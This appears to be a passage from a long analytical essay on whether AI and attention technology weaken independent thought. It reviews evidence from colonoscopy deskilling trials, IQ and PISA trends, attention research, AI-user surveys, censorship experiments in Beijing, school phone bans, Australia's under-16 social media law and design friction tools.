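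Sharma and colleagues suggest that such convergence may be a sign of distorted action, but it need not be. A hundred job applicants might each prefer the chatbot's opening line to their own, and each letter might still say what its author meant. No applicant would have lost any autonomy. The employer who has to read the letters would be worse off and, if the same thing happened to arguments and research ideas, so would everyone who relies on other people to think of something different. An individual writer is also unlikely to notice the convergence, because she sees only her own draft.

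Drafts written with AI may resemble one another because people paste in the model's sentences or because they have absorbed its way of framing a subject. Similarity from pasting should disappear the next time people write without the tool, while similarity from absorbed framing could last much longer. Only absorbed framing would be evidence of harm to independent thought, and researchers cannot tell which cause is at work by measuring how similar assisted drafts are.

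### Doctors working without AI

The best-known evidence that workers lose a skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues.

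Researchers examined records from four Polish centres for the three months before and after AI software was introduced. They compared only examinations done without the software, which doctors continued to perform after it arrived. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations beforehand and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. If AI caused the whole fall, the doctors missed adenomas in about one extra patient in every 17. The difference remained after statistical adjustment for other factors.

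But the researchers did not assign the software at random. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, or detection may vary with the season or may already have been falling. The margin of error is also wide, from a fall of 1.6 points to a fall of 10.5.

A newer trial from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens after doctors stop using the software. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because these are easier to record than adenomas, which need a laboratory test to confirm.

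| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better, which could happen by chance alone.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the software. Earlier eye-tracking research found that doctors' eyes moved less when they used such software, which may help explain the pattern. A doctor used to waiting for the software's box to appear might search less carefully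 on days without it, then recover the habit of searching once she no longer has the software at all.

The Norwegian trial can't confirm this, because it did not measure unaided work during the period of AI use, so nobody knows whether those doctors ever declined. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, and doctors who get so little from a tool may never come to rely on it. The result is also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, and the group had been gaining practice for about a year and a half by then, which could have hidden a loss.

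Together, the two studies make a short-term decline plausible and give some reason to hope it reverses. But these doctors, like most participants in the chatbot experiments, had learned the skill before they had the software. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

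## Population trends and surveys

If feeds or AI had already weakened most people's thinking, scores should have fallen on the tests that schools, armies and psychologists have given to large numbers of people for decades. Scores on several of these tests have fallen, sharply in some countries, but it is hard to link the declines to technology, and some began before feeds or chatbots existed. No country regularly tests whether people check and revise their beliefs, so the evidence is limited to abilities that independent thought relies on, such as reasoning, reading and concentration.

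### Intelligence tests

Average scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century, typically by three to five IQ points a decade. (An IQ of 100 is average, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.) Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. In several European countries, scores have since stopped rising or started to fall.

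Norway has some of the best data, because its army tested most young men before military service. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) covers men born between 1962 and 1991. According to the magazine Reason, their average IQ score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989.

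One theory for the fall in average scores was that less intelligent parents were having more children. If so, brothers born several years apart should still have had similar scores, because only the mix of families would have changed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found instead that the differences between brothers followed the same rise and fall as the national average. Something in the men's surroundings must have changed, but the researchers say in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame* that their analysis cannot identify what.

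The decline began too early for social media feeds to have started it. Norwegian men took the test at about 18 or 19, so the highest-scoring group took it around 1994 and the lowest-scoring group around 2008, when very few teenagers had owned a smartphone. Television, video games or changes in schooling could have started the decline. The comparison of brothers is mildly reassuring, because a change in surroundings that lowers scores within one family could presumably be undone.

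*Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) analysed the answers of 394,378 U.S. adults who took a free online personality survey between 2006 and 2018. The survey included some reasoning questions, and the study compared people of the same age in different years. The table converts the study's average yearly changes for people aged 18 to 60 into IQ points.

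| Type of question | Years | Approximate total change |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the missing shape in a pattern | 2006–2018 | −1.6 |
| Continuing a series of letters or numbers | 2006–2018 | −2.2 |
| Vocabulary, logic and general knowledge | 2006–2018 | +0.4 |
| Picturing a cube after it has turned | 2011–2018 | +3.2 |

The changes are small, and the largest falls are among 18- to 22-year-olds. The result for letter and number series also depends on which questions and years are included. When the researchers added a ninth question and used only data from 2011 onward, the average trend was flat, although the youngest adults' scores still fell.

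The people taking the survey changed too. Many early participants probably heard about it from their lecturers or at academic conferences, while later ones were more likely to find it through social media or news articles. A less academic audience would lower the average score even if nobody's reasoning had got worse. Later participants were also better educated, and scores fell more steeply when the researchers compared people with the same level of education. This could reflect a real decline, or it could be because colleges were admitting a wider range of students.

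Participants had come for feedback on their personalities, so they may have put less and less effort into the puzzles. Dworak told Northwestern University, "It could just be that they're getting worse at taking tests." Neither falling effort nor a broader audience easily explains why scores rose on the cube questions, which were the hardest. Dworak and colleagues suggest that video games may have given people practice at such tasks, but did not test this. Their data end four years before the release of ChatGPT, so they cannot be used to assess the effects of chatbots.

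### School tests and adult literacy

The most worrying figures come from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The latest round, in 2025, tested 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. Between 2015 and 2025, average scores across OECD members fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics (OECD, 2026). Students of this age normally gain about 20 points in a year of school, so the fall in reading equals nearly a year and a half of school.

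Technology is a popular explanation for the decline in teen reading. The Reuters report by Thomas (2026), *Teen reading slumps to worst this century*, blames screen time in its headline and describes teenagers as "more accustomed to smartphones than Shakespeare". The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* is more cautious. It finds that neither flaws in the test nor changes in the student population explain the decline, and concludes that it probably has many causes.

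Scores in the three subjects began falling at different times. Science peaked in 2009 and reading in 2012, while mathematics held up until 2018, then dropped sharply. The spread of smartphones best fits the timing of the decline in reading. AI can explain only the decline after the 2022 tests, which students took before ChatGPT's release. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by a further 14 points, about half of the decade's total decline, and science scores did not change.

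Countries also differ enormously. The table shows the trend in points per decade since 2015.

| | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | −62 | −34 | −25 |
| Finland | −55 | −45 | −26 |
| OECD average | −27 | −24 | −7 |
| United Kingdom | −7 | −9 | 0 |
| Japan | −7 | −3 | +5 |
| Taiwan | +14 | +9 | +14 |
| Türkiye | +34 | +35 | +62 |

Teenagers in Japan, Britain and Taiwan have phones too, so phones alone cannot explain why Dutch and Finnish scores fell so much further. Phones might, for example, do more damage where schools are less strict about them, but the averages do not show this. The American reading trend was also only −7, but Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026) reports that the OECD could not rule out bias in the American results because some schools' responses were incomplete.

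The kinds of mistakes students make are more suggestive. Success rates fell fastest on questions about long texts. Between 2018 and 2022, students' performance fell more on evaluating what they had read than on finding a single fact. In the OECD analysis, the share of "hasty readers", who respond quickly and wrongly to simple sentences, rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025, though the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* gives 9% for 2025.

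OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles, 2018-2025* reports evidence against shorter concentration spans as an explanation for the fall in reading scores. PISA lasts two hours, and the organisers decide at random which subject each student takes first. If students had lost stamina, reading scores should have fallen most among those who did reading in the second hour, but in most countries they fell at least as much among those who did it first. Students were also slightly less likely than before to show a common sign of inattention, ticking the same box all the way down a questionnaire whose statements contradict one another.

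So students don't seem to tire faster than they used to. But they report making less effort, and more of them rush from the start, which points to a decline in willingness to read carefully. This matters for independent thought, which requires the willingness to check a claim as well as the ability. However, PISA has low stakes for students, and a teenager who rushes through it may still read a contract or a message from a girlfriend carefully.

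Changes in schools could explain part of the decline. Teachers reported spending 16% of class time keeping order in 2024, up from 13% in 2018. The share of fourth-grade pupils who were absent at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. The length of pandemic closures explains little. Sweden's reading scores fell by about 21 points even though it kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, while Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks and had no significant fall.

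According to PISA, 46% of students in OECD countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Students who say they use AI to draft their written work scored lower than those who say they don't, but weak writers have more reason to ask for a draft, so this gap does not show that AI lowered anyone's score. Among frequent users, those who used AI to help them learn and had been taught to judge its answers did better than those who had not been taught this.

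Low reading scores at 15 may not persist into adulthood. OECD analysts compared students who took PISA in 2009 with adults born in 1992–94 who took a literacy test in early adulthood or at around 30. In Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and many other countries, literacy was higher at each later stage. In Hungary, Korea and New Zealand, it rose after 15, then fell back. Most of these people would have got their first smartphones in their late teens or early twenties, yet in the first group of countries their reading still improved. The comparison is approximate because the tests differ and were taken by different people.

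In the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, literacy among adults as a whole had clearly risen over roughly a decade only in Denmark and Finland, and had stagnated or fallen elsewhere. Ageing populations and the arrival of more people still learning the language may explain part of this. Finnish adults improved over much the same years in which Finnish teenagers' reading fell by more than almost any other country's. A cause that affected all phone users equally would not produce that pattern.

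### Attention spans

Many articles claim that the average attention span has fallen to about eight seconds, supposedly shorter than a goldfish's. A 2015 marketing report by Microsoft Canada popularised the figure, which it took from a website called Statistic Brain. When the BBC contacted the website's listed sources in 2017, they could find no record of research behind the number. It is also unclear what the number would measure, since people routinely watch two-hour films. Neatorama's *We Pay Better Attention Now Than 30 Years Ago, Study Says* (2023) gives the figure as 8.25 seconds while reporting on research that found concentration improving.

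That research was a meta-analysis by Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig (2023), *Is there a Flynn effect for attention*. It covers 287 samples totalling 21,291 people from 32 countries who took the d2 Test of Attention between 1990 and 2021. The test consists of rows of the letters d and p with small dashes above and below them, and people have a few minutes to cross out every d with exactly two dashes. Adults' concentration scores rose moderately over the three decades.

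PsyPost's *Selective attention scores of adults have been increasing over generations, study finds* (2024) reports that children's concentration scores did not rise. Children worked faster but made more errors, which the researchers think may reflect a more impulsive approach to tests. This resembles the hasty reading in PISA. Similar results from two such different tests make it more plausible that children have become quicker and less careful, although neither test can show why.

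The adult result is good evidence against a general collapse in the ability to concentrate. But it comes from a single short test, and people may have become more familiar with such tests. It also measures what people can do when a psychologist asks them to concentrate, which may be very different from what they do at their desks.

Gloria Mark, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, has measured how long people at their desks spend on one screen before switching to another. The average was two and a half minutes in 2004, about 75 seconds in 2012, and about 47 seconds in later studies. Her studies were small and covered particular workplaces, but they are much better evidence of fragmenting attention than the popular claim that people now have shorter attention spans than goldfish. They don't show that people have lost the capacity to concentrate, because someone who checks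 her email every minute may do so out of habit or because her manager expects a quick reply.

Researchers have also measured how long the public as a whole pays attention to a topic. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2019) found that hashtags stayed in Twitter's top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 but only 11.9 hours in 2016. It found a similar acceleration in books and cinema-going over longer periods, but not in scientific papers.

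Topics could rise and fall faster even if each person's attention span were unchanged, although newspapers reported this trend as proof that attention spans were shrinking. In the researchers' model, topics compete for a fixed amount of attention, and they turn over faster because people produce and consume more of them. Someone who read for an hour every evening in both years might read about one scandal in 2013 and three in 2016. The public might still make worse decisions if no problem stayed in view long enough for people to understand it, but tests of individual concentration would not detect that.

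### Surveys of AI users

Test scores arrive slowly, so researchers have also asked people how AI affects their thinking. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described over 900 examples of using AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The workers also said their thinking had shifted from producing work themselves to checking and combining what the AI produced.

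This is a useful account of what the work feels like, but it does not measure how well people think, and people are poor judges of their own reasoning. Making less effort is also sometimes sensible. For example, a person who trusts AI to alphabetize a list has no reason to think critically about the result.

Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) surveyed over 600 people in Britain and found a correlation of −0.68 between AI use and critical thinking. People who used AI more also offloaded more of their thinking, and younger participants relied on AI more and had lower critical thinking scores. Taken at face value, the correlation means that AI use accounts for almost half of the variation in critical thinking, a surprisingly large share given that education, intelligence and other factors also matter. Much of the questionnaire relied on self-reports. Someone in a self-critical mood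 may say both that she depends on AI and that she seldom checks her sources, which would strengthen the correlation.

Age is a possible confounder, meaning it could affect both AI use and test scores. Young people adopt new software early and have had less education and experience, so they could use AI more and score lower without one causing the other. Causation could also run the other way, if people who find reasoning difficult turn to AI for help.

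Suppose 500 strong reasoners each score 70 on a test and 500 weak reasoners each score 50, and AI has no effect on anybody. If 20% of the strong reasoners and 80% of the weak ones use AI heavily, the heavy users will average 54 and everyone else 66. Researchers who surveyed these people would find a 12-point gap and might blame AI for it. They could check this by testing the same people again two years later. In this example the gap would still be 12 points, but if AI were harming the heavy users, it should have grown.

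Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, analysed essays by 49 pupils at three Swiss schools on whether AI changes what it means to learn. Thirty-nine pupils linked relying on AI to thinking less, and eight described AI that made them think more deeply. The essays show that these pupils know about the problem and can imagine a better tool, but the essay question practically invited them to discuss the problem.

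Surveys like these were a good reason to run the randomised experiments on chatbots, which have since found smaller effects than a correlation of −0.68 would suggest.

### Calculators, search engines and satellite navigation

People predicted that earlier tools would damage thinking too, and some of those predictions have now had decades to come true.

When pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s, many parents and teachers feared that children would never learn arithmetic. This fear was largely wrong, perhaps because schools made children learn to add and multiply first. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was pupils aged about nine or ten, whose basic skills seemed to suffer from sustained use. A 2003 review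 by Aimee Ellington also found that calculator use did no general harm to pupils' skills when they were tested without calculators. Some skills disappeared, such as working out square roots by hand, but mostly because schools stopped teaching them.

The evidence on web search is mixed. In a 2011 paper, Betsy Sparrow and colleagues found that people remembered facts less well if they expected a computer to save them, but were good at remembering where to find them. A later project failed to reproduce one of the paper's experiments. In 2015 Matthew Fisher and colleagues found that searching the internet made people overrate their own knowledge, even on subjects they had not looked up. This overconfidence may matter more for independent thought than forgetting facts does.

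The writer Nicholas Carr made a broader prediction in 2010, that pages full of links would encourage skimming at the expense of deep reading. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (Lahlou, 2025) repeats it. PISA students' growing trouble with long texts fits this prediction, which has held up better than the one about calculators. However, worse discipline and more absence from school could also have contributed to the students' trouble.

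Satellite navigation provides the clearest case of a loss. In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 drivers and found that those who had used it more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and heavier use in between was associated with a steeper decline. Heavy users did not report having had a poor sense of direction to begin with, which counts against reverse causation, but 13 people is too few to settle the matter. Americans got better at picturing rotated cubes as navigation apps spread, so any loss seems to be confined to finding one's way rather than affecting spatial reasoning in general.

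When earlier tools weakened a skill, it was mostly the skill they replaced. People can manage without long division or a good sense of direction, so the loss is more worrying with chatbots, which can take over many of the skills that make up independent thought. Schools also controlled when children got calculators in class, but a ten-year-old with a phone can ask a chatbot to do her homework before she has learned to do it herself.

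## Whether people recover: evidence from history, bans and design changes

Nobody has observed a society lose the capacity for independent thought and then try to regain it. The closest historical cases are countries where the government controlled what people could read or what children learned at school. More recently, schools, legislatures and software designers have tried to reduce people's dependence on phones. These cases give some idea of how quickly people recover after the pressure is removed, and who has to remove it.

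### Beijing students and the uncensored internet

Chinese students in 2015 had grown up with an internet where the government blocked Google, Facebook and many of the best-known foreign news sites. Software to get around the block cost at most $25 a month, yet only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for it. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited about 1,800 undergraduates at two Beijing universities. They randomly chose two thirds of those who didn't already use such software and gave them free access for 18 months.

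Only 55% of the students who received the software and nothing else ever activated it. The others probably hadn't missed the message, because 86% of the students who won a free video subscription, announced in the same way, activated it within a week. Students who used the software regularly spent over an hour a day on foreign websites, mostly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them visited a foreign news site more than twice a week.

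Another group received the software and four months of encouragement. For the first two months, the researchers sent them newsletters about foreign news outlets and how their reporting differed from China's. The newsletters had hardly any effect. Over the next two months, the researchers set four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition, and paid $2.50 for each correct answer. The students began reading the paper and were still reading it a year after the quizzes ended. On average, including those who never switched the software on, they read it for 3.4 minutes a week more than students who had only the software. Among regular users of the software, the difference was 6.7 minutes. By comparison, paying subscribers in the United States averaged only about 13 minutes a week on the paper's website.

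When the free subscription ran out, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it. About a fifth of the students who had received only the software also planned to keep it, so news wasn't the only reason to renew.

Almost all the students had known from the start that the government censored the internet, but many thought that foreign news would add little to what they already read. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang said that "we need to tell people where to look". His results suggest that this is not enough, because the newsletters showed students exactly where to look and they didn't go. They changed their habits only after spending some time reading foreign news. Still, $10 and a few months were enough to create some willingness to look in students who had shown almost none.

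The reading also changed what they thought. More than a year after the last quiz, encouraged students knew more about recent events that the Chinese press had not covered, trusted the central government less by 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and talked about politics more. But they were much less accurate than unexposed students when the researchers asked both groups to predict where the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 and rewarded good guesses. The encouraged group's average prediction was 3,046 and the unexposed students' was about 3,364, while the index closed at 3,307. One guess about share prices proves very little, but Chen and Yang also say they cannot tell how far the foreign press informed the students and how far it persuaded them.

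These students were among China's best educated people. They lacked information and any wish to look for it, but they could reason well, so the experiment does not show that people can regain a skill they have lost. They also passed on little of what they learned. If a student knew about a censored event, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. In the researchers' simulations, giving the software to many more students would leave most of them uninformed, while giving it to every student, with encouragement, would eventually inform everyone.

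The encouragement had to come from someone who already valued what the students were missing and was free to offer it. At the second university, the researchers had to stop recruiting early because of political pressure.

### Beliefs learned in childhood

Adults who learn that their newspapers left things out can read other newspapers, but beliefs taught to six-year-olds at school may be harder to shift. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) compared Germans of different ages using surveys from 1996 and 2006. As Voigtländer and Voth explain in *Taught to hate*, the surveys included questions such as whether Jews exploit their status as victims for financial gain.

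In postwar surveys, Germans who grew up under the Nazis were much more anti-Semitic than those born earlier or later. The share with extreme views was two to three times as high as in the population as a whole. A child who started school in 1935 was about 16 when the regime fell and 77 at the time of the second survey, after six decades in a country that taught the opposite (or, in the East, under a different dictatorship). Old age doesn't explain the difference, because people born before the Nazi generation were less prejudiced. So a large number of people never recovered, although most of those schooled under the Nazis did not hold extreme views when surveyed.

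Germany did much better than these individuals, because children born later went to different schools. This is the most encouraging fact about recovery across generations, and it fits the argument that each child starts afresh. But children also learn from their parents. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, an earlier working paper by the same economists (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), found that places where people had voted for anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1933 still had more anti-Jewish attitudes around the end of the twentieth century. Another of their 2012 papers found that towns that had massacred their Jews during the Black Death, in 1348–50, were more likely to attack them in the 1920s, nearly 600 years later. The link was weak or absent in towns with a lot of trade or many newcomers.

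Attitudes in the former East Germany have changed faster. In 2007 Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln reported that, years after reunification, East Germans were still more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for people. The gap was closing, and they estimated that it would disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification, partly through the deaths of older people and partly because the living were changing their minds. Wanting a generous state isn't a sign of poor judgement, though, so the study measures how long a regime's influence lasts, not how long any damage lasts.

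Evidence from East Germany also suggests that people may not use better information to question their rulers. Many East Germans could receive West German television. Chen and Yang cite a study by Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller which found that watching it made people more supportive of the East German regime. Kern and Hainmueller argued that people mostly watched it for entertainment, which made life under the regime easier to bear. Some of the students in Beijing similarly used their new software for YouTube.

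In these cases, beliefs can last a lifetime in people who learned them young, but they fade in later generations if schools and neighbours change. They can last for centuries where little disturbs them. Germany got new schools after outside powers defeated and occupied it. If the whole world were in the same condition, there would be no outside power to intervene.

### Banning phones in schools

School phone bans separate pupils from their phones for only a few hours a day, and their effects are mixed and mostly modest. In 2016 Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy found that test scores at 91 English schools rose by about 0.06 standard deviations on average after bans. Scores rose by about 0.14 among the weakest pupils and did not improve among the strongest. A similar Swedish study in 2020 found no effect. In a large Florida district, David Figlio and Umut Özek found that suspensions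 rose in the first year of a ban, as teachers enforced it, and that test scores improved slightly in the second.

The best evidence comes from an Indian trial published in 2025, in which Alp Sungu and colleagues randomly chose which of nearly 17,000 college students had to hand in their phones before class. The ban raised grades by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd or 54th. The gains were again larger for weaker students. The ban also made students more favourable to restricting phones. Like the Beijing students, they seem to have valued the alternative more once they had tried it.

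None of this shows that children's attention recovers in general. A study of 30 English secondary schools, also from 2025, found that pupils at schools with strict phone rules used their phones less during the school day, but their total use and mental well-being were not clearly different. The study compared existing schools and did not assign the rules at random, but it suggests that the effect of a ban may be limited to the school day.

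### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms can be fined, but children and parents face no penalty. In principle, the law could get a child's friends off a platform at the same time as the child, which no family can do alone.

A year later, the published results cover only the first three months. For *Early days, early insights* (2026), Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 and their parents just before the law took effect and again in March and April.

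| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who say most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who say those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

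According to 정 and 신 in *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*, a report for the Korean broadcaster SBS, children's use fell from 85.9% to 81.5%, much less than their account ownership, and children can watch a good deal without an account. A separate Australian study of 408 adolescents, published in the *British Medical Journal*, found no significant change in use or time spent. Social Media Today reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by March, but one child can have several accounts and can open another after one is removed.

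Children could easily keep their accounts. Half of those who still had one told the regulator that the platform hadn't yet asked their age. Others had typed in a false age, or the platform's software had overestimated it. Few needed a parent's help or software to disguise their location. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected the regulator to take five platforms to court, and that "platforms are failing to comply with the law" (The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*).

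The regulator found little change in children's well-being or in what they did offline, but too few children left social media for this to show whether leaving helps them. If the whole 4.4-point fall in use came from children who stopped completely, and each of them gained half a standard deviation of well-being (a large effect), the average across all children would rise by only 0.022 standard deviations. That is far too little to detect in a survey of around 1,000 families.

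The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell by 11 points, more than twice as much as actual use. Some children may simply have become more discreet about using it. But if people stay on a platform mainly because they think everyone else is there, this belief might have to change before their behaviour does. Louise Holly, a digital health researcher at the University of Geneva, said in Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026) that it was unrealistic to expect habits to change radically in three months. The regulator's twelve-month survey, scheduled for November and December 2026, will be a better test if platforms have started checking ages properly by then.

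It may also come too late for the law in its present form, which Reddit and a civil liberties group have asked Australia's High Court to strike down. According to International Business Times Australia's *Australia's High Court Begins Two-Day Hearing on Under-16 Social Media Ban Challenge*, they argue that the law burdens political communication and keeps teenagers out of public debate. If they are right, the law could harm the young minds that some people say it protects, because arguing about politics is one way teenagers learn to think.

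### Courts and new laws

There was a great deal of resistance to attention technology in 2026, which suggests that it had not made people unable to notice what it was doing to them. In March a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google liable in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case brought by a young woman who said that using their platforms as a child had damaged her mental health. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The jury accepted that the design itself could be at fault. The verdict concerns one person's injuries and could be overturned on appeal, but thousands of similar claims were pending. Internazionale also reports that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion and change its products to settle a case alleging that it had deliberately built in addictive features.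 Companies settle for many reasons, so the agreement does not establish that Meta did harm.

Australia has begun to regulate design too. On 25 November its parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide turnover. According to Infobae's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a redes sociales, juegos y chatbots* (2026), companies must assess at least once a year whether their features could cause addictive behaviour, and social media platforms must keep under-16s away from recommendations, endless feeds and feedback features. The law also covers AI chatbots, and one law firm reads it as requiring companies to protect minors from material that simulates emotional intimacy and encourages dependence in place of human relationships. The law was awaiting royal assent in early December and would apply a year after that.

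The law may also endanger independent thought in a different way. Most technology companies opposed it because it lets officials decide some of what counts as harmful, and free speech advocates said that some of its categories were too broad (Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026)). The companies have an obvious interest in objecting, but Chinese censorship is a reason to take the objection seriously. Rules about endless scrolling seem less likely to create this danger than rules about opinions.

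The European Union has gone furthest towards banning manipulation itself. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban applies only if people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

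The ban's wording is close to a philosopher's definition of manipulation, but it would be hard to apply to most of the harms that worry critics. A regulator would need to show that a particular technique led people to a particular harmful decision. A writing assistant that moves a million users slightly towards one view of the death penalty may not cause anyone significant harm, and a chatbot that does a student's homework because she asked it to isn't manipulating her. The ban has not yet produced a well-known case, so although it suggests that legislators have noticed the problem, it is weaker evidence that they can stop it.

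The campaigns behind these laws are largely about children who were bullied, became ill or died, and whose parents could say what had happened to them. Gradually worsening judgement has no such victims. Societies can still react to technology they fear, but it is much less certain that they would react to a loss nobody could see. A public response also does not prove that the public is right, since some psychologists think the evidence linking social media to poor mental health is rather weak.

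### Limits, pauses and tutors that withhold answers

Design changes are easier to reverse than laws and can leave people free to choose, but people can also ignore them.

A little friction can noticeably reduce how often people open apps they want to use less. The app One sec makes users wait and take a breath when they try to open an app they have selected for this, then asks whether they still want to open it. In a 2023 study, David Grüning and colleagues followed 280 users for six weeks. The users gave up on 36% of their attempts, and by the sixth week they were also trying to open the selected apps 37% less often. But they had all installed One sec to restrain themselves, and the main study had no control group.

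Most people never install a tool to limit their screen time. In 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit that was on by default for teenagers, so it reached nearly all of them, though they could pass it by entering a code. Company documents that became public during a lawsuit the following year showed that in tests the limit had barely reduced teenagers' average use, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

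A stronger tool can do just as little if few people choose it. The time limits in *Digital Addiction* cut use by about 28 minutes a day per user. If only 5% of an app's ordinary users turned on the same limits, average use would fall by 1.4 minutes a day, almost exactly the reduction TikTok achieved. The new Australian law will let the government require platforms to offer a feed showing only accounts the user follows. *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (Goel, 2026) describes this as giving users greater control. It probably will, but the effect will depend on how many people switch and which feed is the default.

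People may also dislike tools that protect their thinking. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as asking them to decide first or making them wait for the answer. These reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explaining its advice did. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chose its designs by user satisfaction would drop them. The benefits also went mainly to people who already enjoyed thinking hard.

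The same may be true of tutoring modes that give hints instead of answers. Students in the Turkish maths trial used the hint-giving tutor because the researchers had assigned it to them. ChatGPT has had a study mode since July 2025 that guides students towards the answer with questions, but they can turn it off at any time. Low take-up has limited educational software before. In 2024 Laurence Holt pointed out that well-known studies showing gains from online maths programs were based on the roughly 5% of students who used them as much as their makers recommended.

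Schools can require a tutoring mode in class, as they required long division before calculators. For adults, the most promising options are probably defaults that take a little effort to change and tools that people can commit to in advance, when they are thinking about who they want to be rather than what to watch next.

### When AI supplies most of the advice

The Beijing result depended on a newspaper that the censors did not control. If most people got their advice from AI, the result should carry over fairly well as long as other sources still existed, such as rival models, old books, or people who still worked things out for themselves. Telling people about these sources might do very little, while getting them to use one for a few months could do a lot. But if journalists and teachers relied on the same few models, someone who looked for a second opinion could easily get the same answer.

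It also matters that the students could already read a newspaper critically. Four quizzes restored their wish to read, but someone who had never learned to weigh evidence would need years of practice, and would do worse than their chatbot for most of that time. None of the cases here involved a population that had never learned this skill. School bans provide the closest evidence of what happens when people practise without the technology, and their effects on marks are small and take time to appear.

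Germany recovered from Nazi schooling largely because the next generation had different teachers. AI could make this kind of recovery easier or harder. A ministry that wanted children to reason for themselves could give each of them a patient AI tutor designed not to do their work for them, even if their parents and teachers had forgotten how to reason for themselves. But the same tutor could also train children to defer to it, and it could do so for every generation, whereas the teachers of the 1930s eventually retired. The outcome depends on who controls the tutors and whether anyone can replace them.

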